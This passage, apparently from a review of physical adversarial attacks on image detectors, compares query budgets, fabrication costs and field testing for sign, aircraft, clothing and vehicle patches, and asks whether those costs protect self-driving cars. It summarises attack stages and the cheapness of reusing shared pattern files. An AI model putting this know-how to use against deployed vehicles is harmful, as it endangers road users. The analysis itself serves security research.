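A query means giving the target model one image and recording its answer. *STROKE* (2026) notes that queries take time and money and are subject to limits on how often a user may send them. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per query and allowed one per second, 126,000 queries would cost $126 and take 35 hours.

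That is the average number Feng and colleagues needed for one pair of signs. They assumed the hardest kind of access, in which the model returns only its top label. A small change to the image usually leaves that label the same, so a single query barely indicates which way to change the pattern. They therefore measured the share of 100 simulated views that received the target label. This share changes gradually, but each measurement takes 100 queries.

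The attack has two stages:

1. Cover the victim sign with a picture of the target sign. Remove each small square in turn to see how much the success rate falls, then discard as many unimportant squares as possible.
2. Adjust the colours of the remaining squares. Try ten random directions of change, measure each over 100 views, and combine the results into a rough gradient.

One such gradient costs at least 1,000 queries. With white-box access, 100 gradient evaluations would give a more accurate one.

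To reduce the number of queries, the researchers tried removing squares in a random order, without ranking them first. This cut the average from 126,000 queries to 62,100, and success fell only from 77.8% to 76.4%. Using a single view as well cut the average to 572, but success fell to 19.9%. Most of the queries therefore went toward making the pattern persistent. In their comparison of digital methods, adding EOT roughly doubled the count, from 920,000 to 1.96 million. Another version needed only 5,500 queries and succeeded in 98% of views, but it more or less replaced one sign with another by covering 97% of the image.

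The numbers reported for newer attacks are much lower, partly because these attacks have less demanding requirements. PatchBandit, the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026), uses the detector's confidence scores as well as its labels. It learns which positions in the image are promising, starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls.

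| Attack | What one run produces | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GRAPHITE*, ranked squares | A pattern for one pair of signs | 126,000 (mean) | 77.8% of simulated views |
| *GRAPHITE*, random order | The same | 62,100 (mean) | 76.4% of simulated views |
| *GRAPHITE*, random order and one view | The same | 572 (mean) | 19.9% of simulated views |
| PatchBandit against YOLO v5 | A patch for one image | 1,079 (median) | 77.5% of images |
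| PatchBandit with EOT | The same | 1,582 (median) | 79.3% of images |

EOT raised PatchBandit's median query count by 47%. The success rates in the last two rows were measured on the plain image, with no change of view, so they don't show whether the extra queries made the patch more persistent. Enlarging the patch faster cut the median to 529 queries at almost the same success rate, and starting with a large patch cut it to 133, with a success rate of 71.1%.

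MohajerAnsari and colleagues also give the first of these medians as 49, and use it to claim a more than thousandfold reduction from the 110,000 queries an earlier patch needed. Their two sets of figures for YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN differ by a factor of about 22 throughout, so the smaller ones probably count rounds of 22 queries each. With 1,079 queries, the reduction is about a hundredfold. Even that comparison is not like for like, because the earlier patch was meant to work on many images. *BadPart* (2024) used 300,000 queries to make one patch for many driving scenes, against models that estimate depth or motion.

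Guo and colleagues reduced the search by using four plain squares per aircraft, leaving the attacker to choose only their positions and colours. Testing every part of each aircraft for weak spots raised success against two of three detectors but took many queries. They then combined the weak spots of 306 twin-engine jets into one map and limited most of the squares to the areas it marked. This took far fewer queries per aircraft, and success against YOLO v3 was 77.1%, compared with 78.1% for individual searches and 72.2% with no guidance. But building the map first requires testing individual aircraft for weak spots. The test set apparently also consisted of 306 jets, and if they were the same ones, the result doesn't show how well the map works on new aircraft.

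### Fabrication and field testing

The materials are often cheap. Guo and colleagues cut squares from coloured paper in 75 standard colours and stuck them to four metal model aircraft. YOLO v5 missed all four, but the camera never moved, so the test showed only that the attack survives printing, not that it keeps working as distance and angle change. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses only one or two plain black or white stickers, placed at the same coordinates on different road signs.

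At the other end, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* printed its stickers on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, though an attacker would presumably pay a print shop instead of buying one. The printer didn't guarantee success either. In two of the tests with patches optimised digitally and then printed, the detector's average confidence across five objects was still 0.88 and 0.93.

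Full-size vehicles are expensive to cover, so researchers often use scale models. Liu and colleagues put printed textures on a 1:20 Chevrolet Impala, stood it on a rotating platform and filmed it with a fixed camera. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* reports a test on a 1:18 model covered in matt plastic film, with success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of detectors. A full-size version of that car would need 324 times as much film. Scale models also take up less space, but tests on them leave out much of what a camera records outdoors at full distance.

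People's time can cost more than materials. *BadPatch* (2024) used nine printed adversarial T-shirts and photographs of 20 volunteers in places such as a cafeteria, a shopping mall and an underground station. Collecting and labelling the 1,131 photographs took six months, during which the researchers also revised the method several times.

The square-root rule applies to field tests too. To measure a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 385 independent photographs. Doing that for 75 combinations of distance, angle and light would take nearly 29,000 photographs for a single pattern. Feng and colleagues took 420 photographs of two altered stop signs, photographing each sign five times from each of 14 positions in three kinds of light. One sign got its target label in 201 of its 210 photographs, which is good evidence that it worked overall.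 But five photographs are too few to establish a success rate for any one position and light.

Legal and safety concerns also limit tests on public roads. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* used Street View pictures because altering real signs may be illegal or dangerous.

### Do these costs protect deployed systems?

These requirements may make production cars hard to attack. A production car doesn't return a label for every image an attacker uploads. If each query meant driving past a sign and took one minute, 126,000 queries would take 87 days of nonstop driving. The attacker can use a substitute model instead, but patterns made that way failed in 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on commercial cars. Fooling the detector may not be enough, either. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier driving simulations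 in which attacks caused over 70% misdetection without changing what the whole system did.

An attacker pays most of these costs only once. Suppose a pattern costs $10,000 to design and test and $20 to print. A single copy would cost $10,020, but a thousand copies would cost $30 each. The people who put them up need only the file, not a graphics card, a 3D model or an understanding of the method.

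The effort of designing a pattern matters more when the pattern works on few targets, because the attacker has to repeat the design work for each new one. PatchBandit makes a new patch for every image, a car texture designed on a UV map fits one model of car, and the book patches in *AdvScene* did almost nothing on other books. *CapGen* (2024) partly avoids this repetition by keeping a patch's pattern of light and dark and changing only its colours to match a new scene, which requires no new data collection or optimisation.

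An attacker who needs only one success in a convenient place can also skip much of the researchers' slow work, such as mapping where a pattern fails. If he needs a particular car to miss a particular sign, however, he has to test on that car and may have to start again after a software update. A defender can retrain a model once and protect every vehicle that receives the update.

The need for computing power therefore does little to deter attackers, and the cost of printing does even less. Lack of access to the target is a more serious obstacle, but only until someone finds a pattern that works on it and shares the file. The table compares the main requirements across the cases.

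| Case | Conditions tested | Measure used | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | Indoors and roughly square-on; later tests at 0.5 and 1.5 m | Larger, coarser changes | Visible noise |
| Printed turtle | Any direction, nearly one distance | EOT through a 3D renderer | Rendering, a 3D model and a more visible change |
| Stop-sign stickers | 1.5 to 12 m, up to 60° to the side, and slow drives | Real photographs, a mask and printable colours | Photography and conspicuous stickers |
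| Patches and clothing for people | Different people, postures and scenes, out to 30 m | Many training images, smoothness and models of cloth or movement | Printing garments and filming wearers |
| Painted vehicles | All sides, simulated weather and scale models | Full-body textures and renderers that include weather | 3D models, rendering and covering the whole car |
| Changing cameras | Six consumer devices | Search for the worst simulated camera settings | Training the camera stand-in and extra optimisation |
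| Reconstructed scenes | Nine viewing components, varied one at a time | EOT from a single picture | Photographs for each scene and thousands of renders |
| Commercial cars | Repeated drives past signs in sunshine | Substitute models, or posters from an image generator | Test drives and lack of access to the car's model |
| Written instructions and stripes | Varied positions and light for the signs; short projected attacks for the stripes | Coarse lettering and repeating patterns | Model queries and readable text for the signs; a projector for the driving test |
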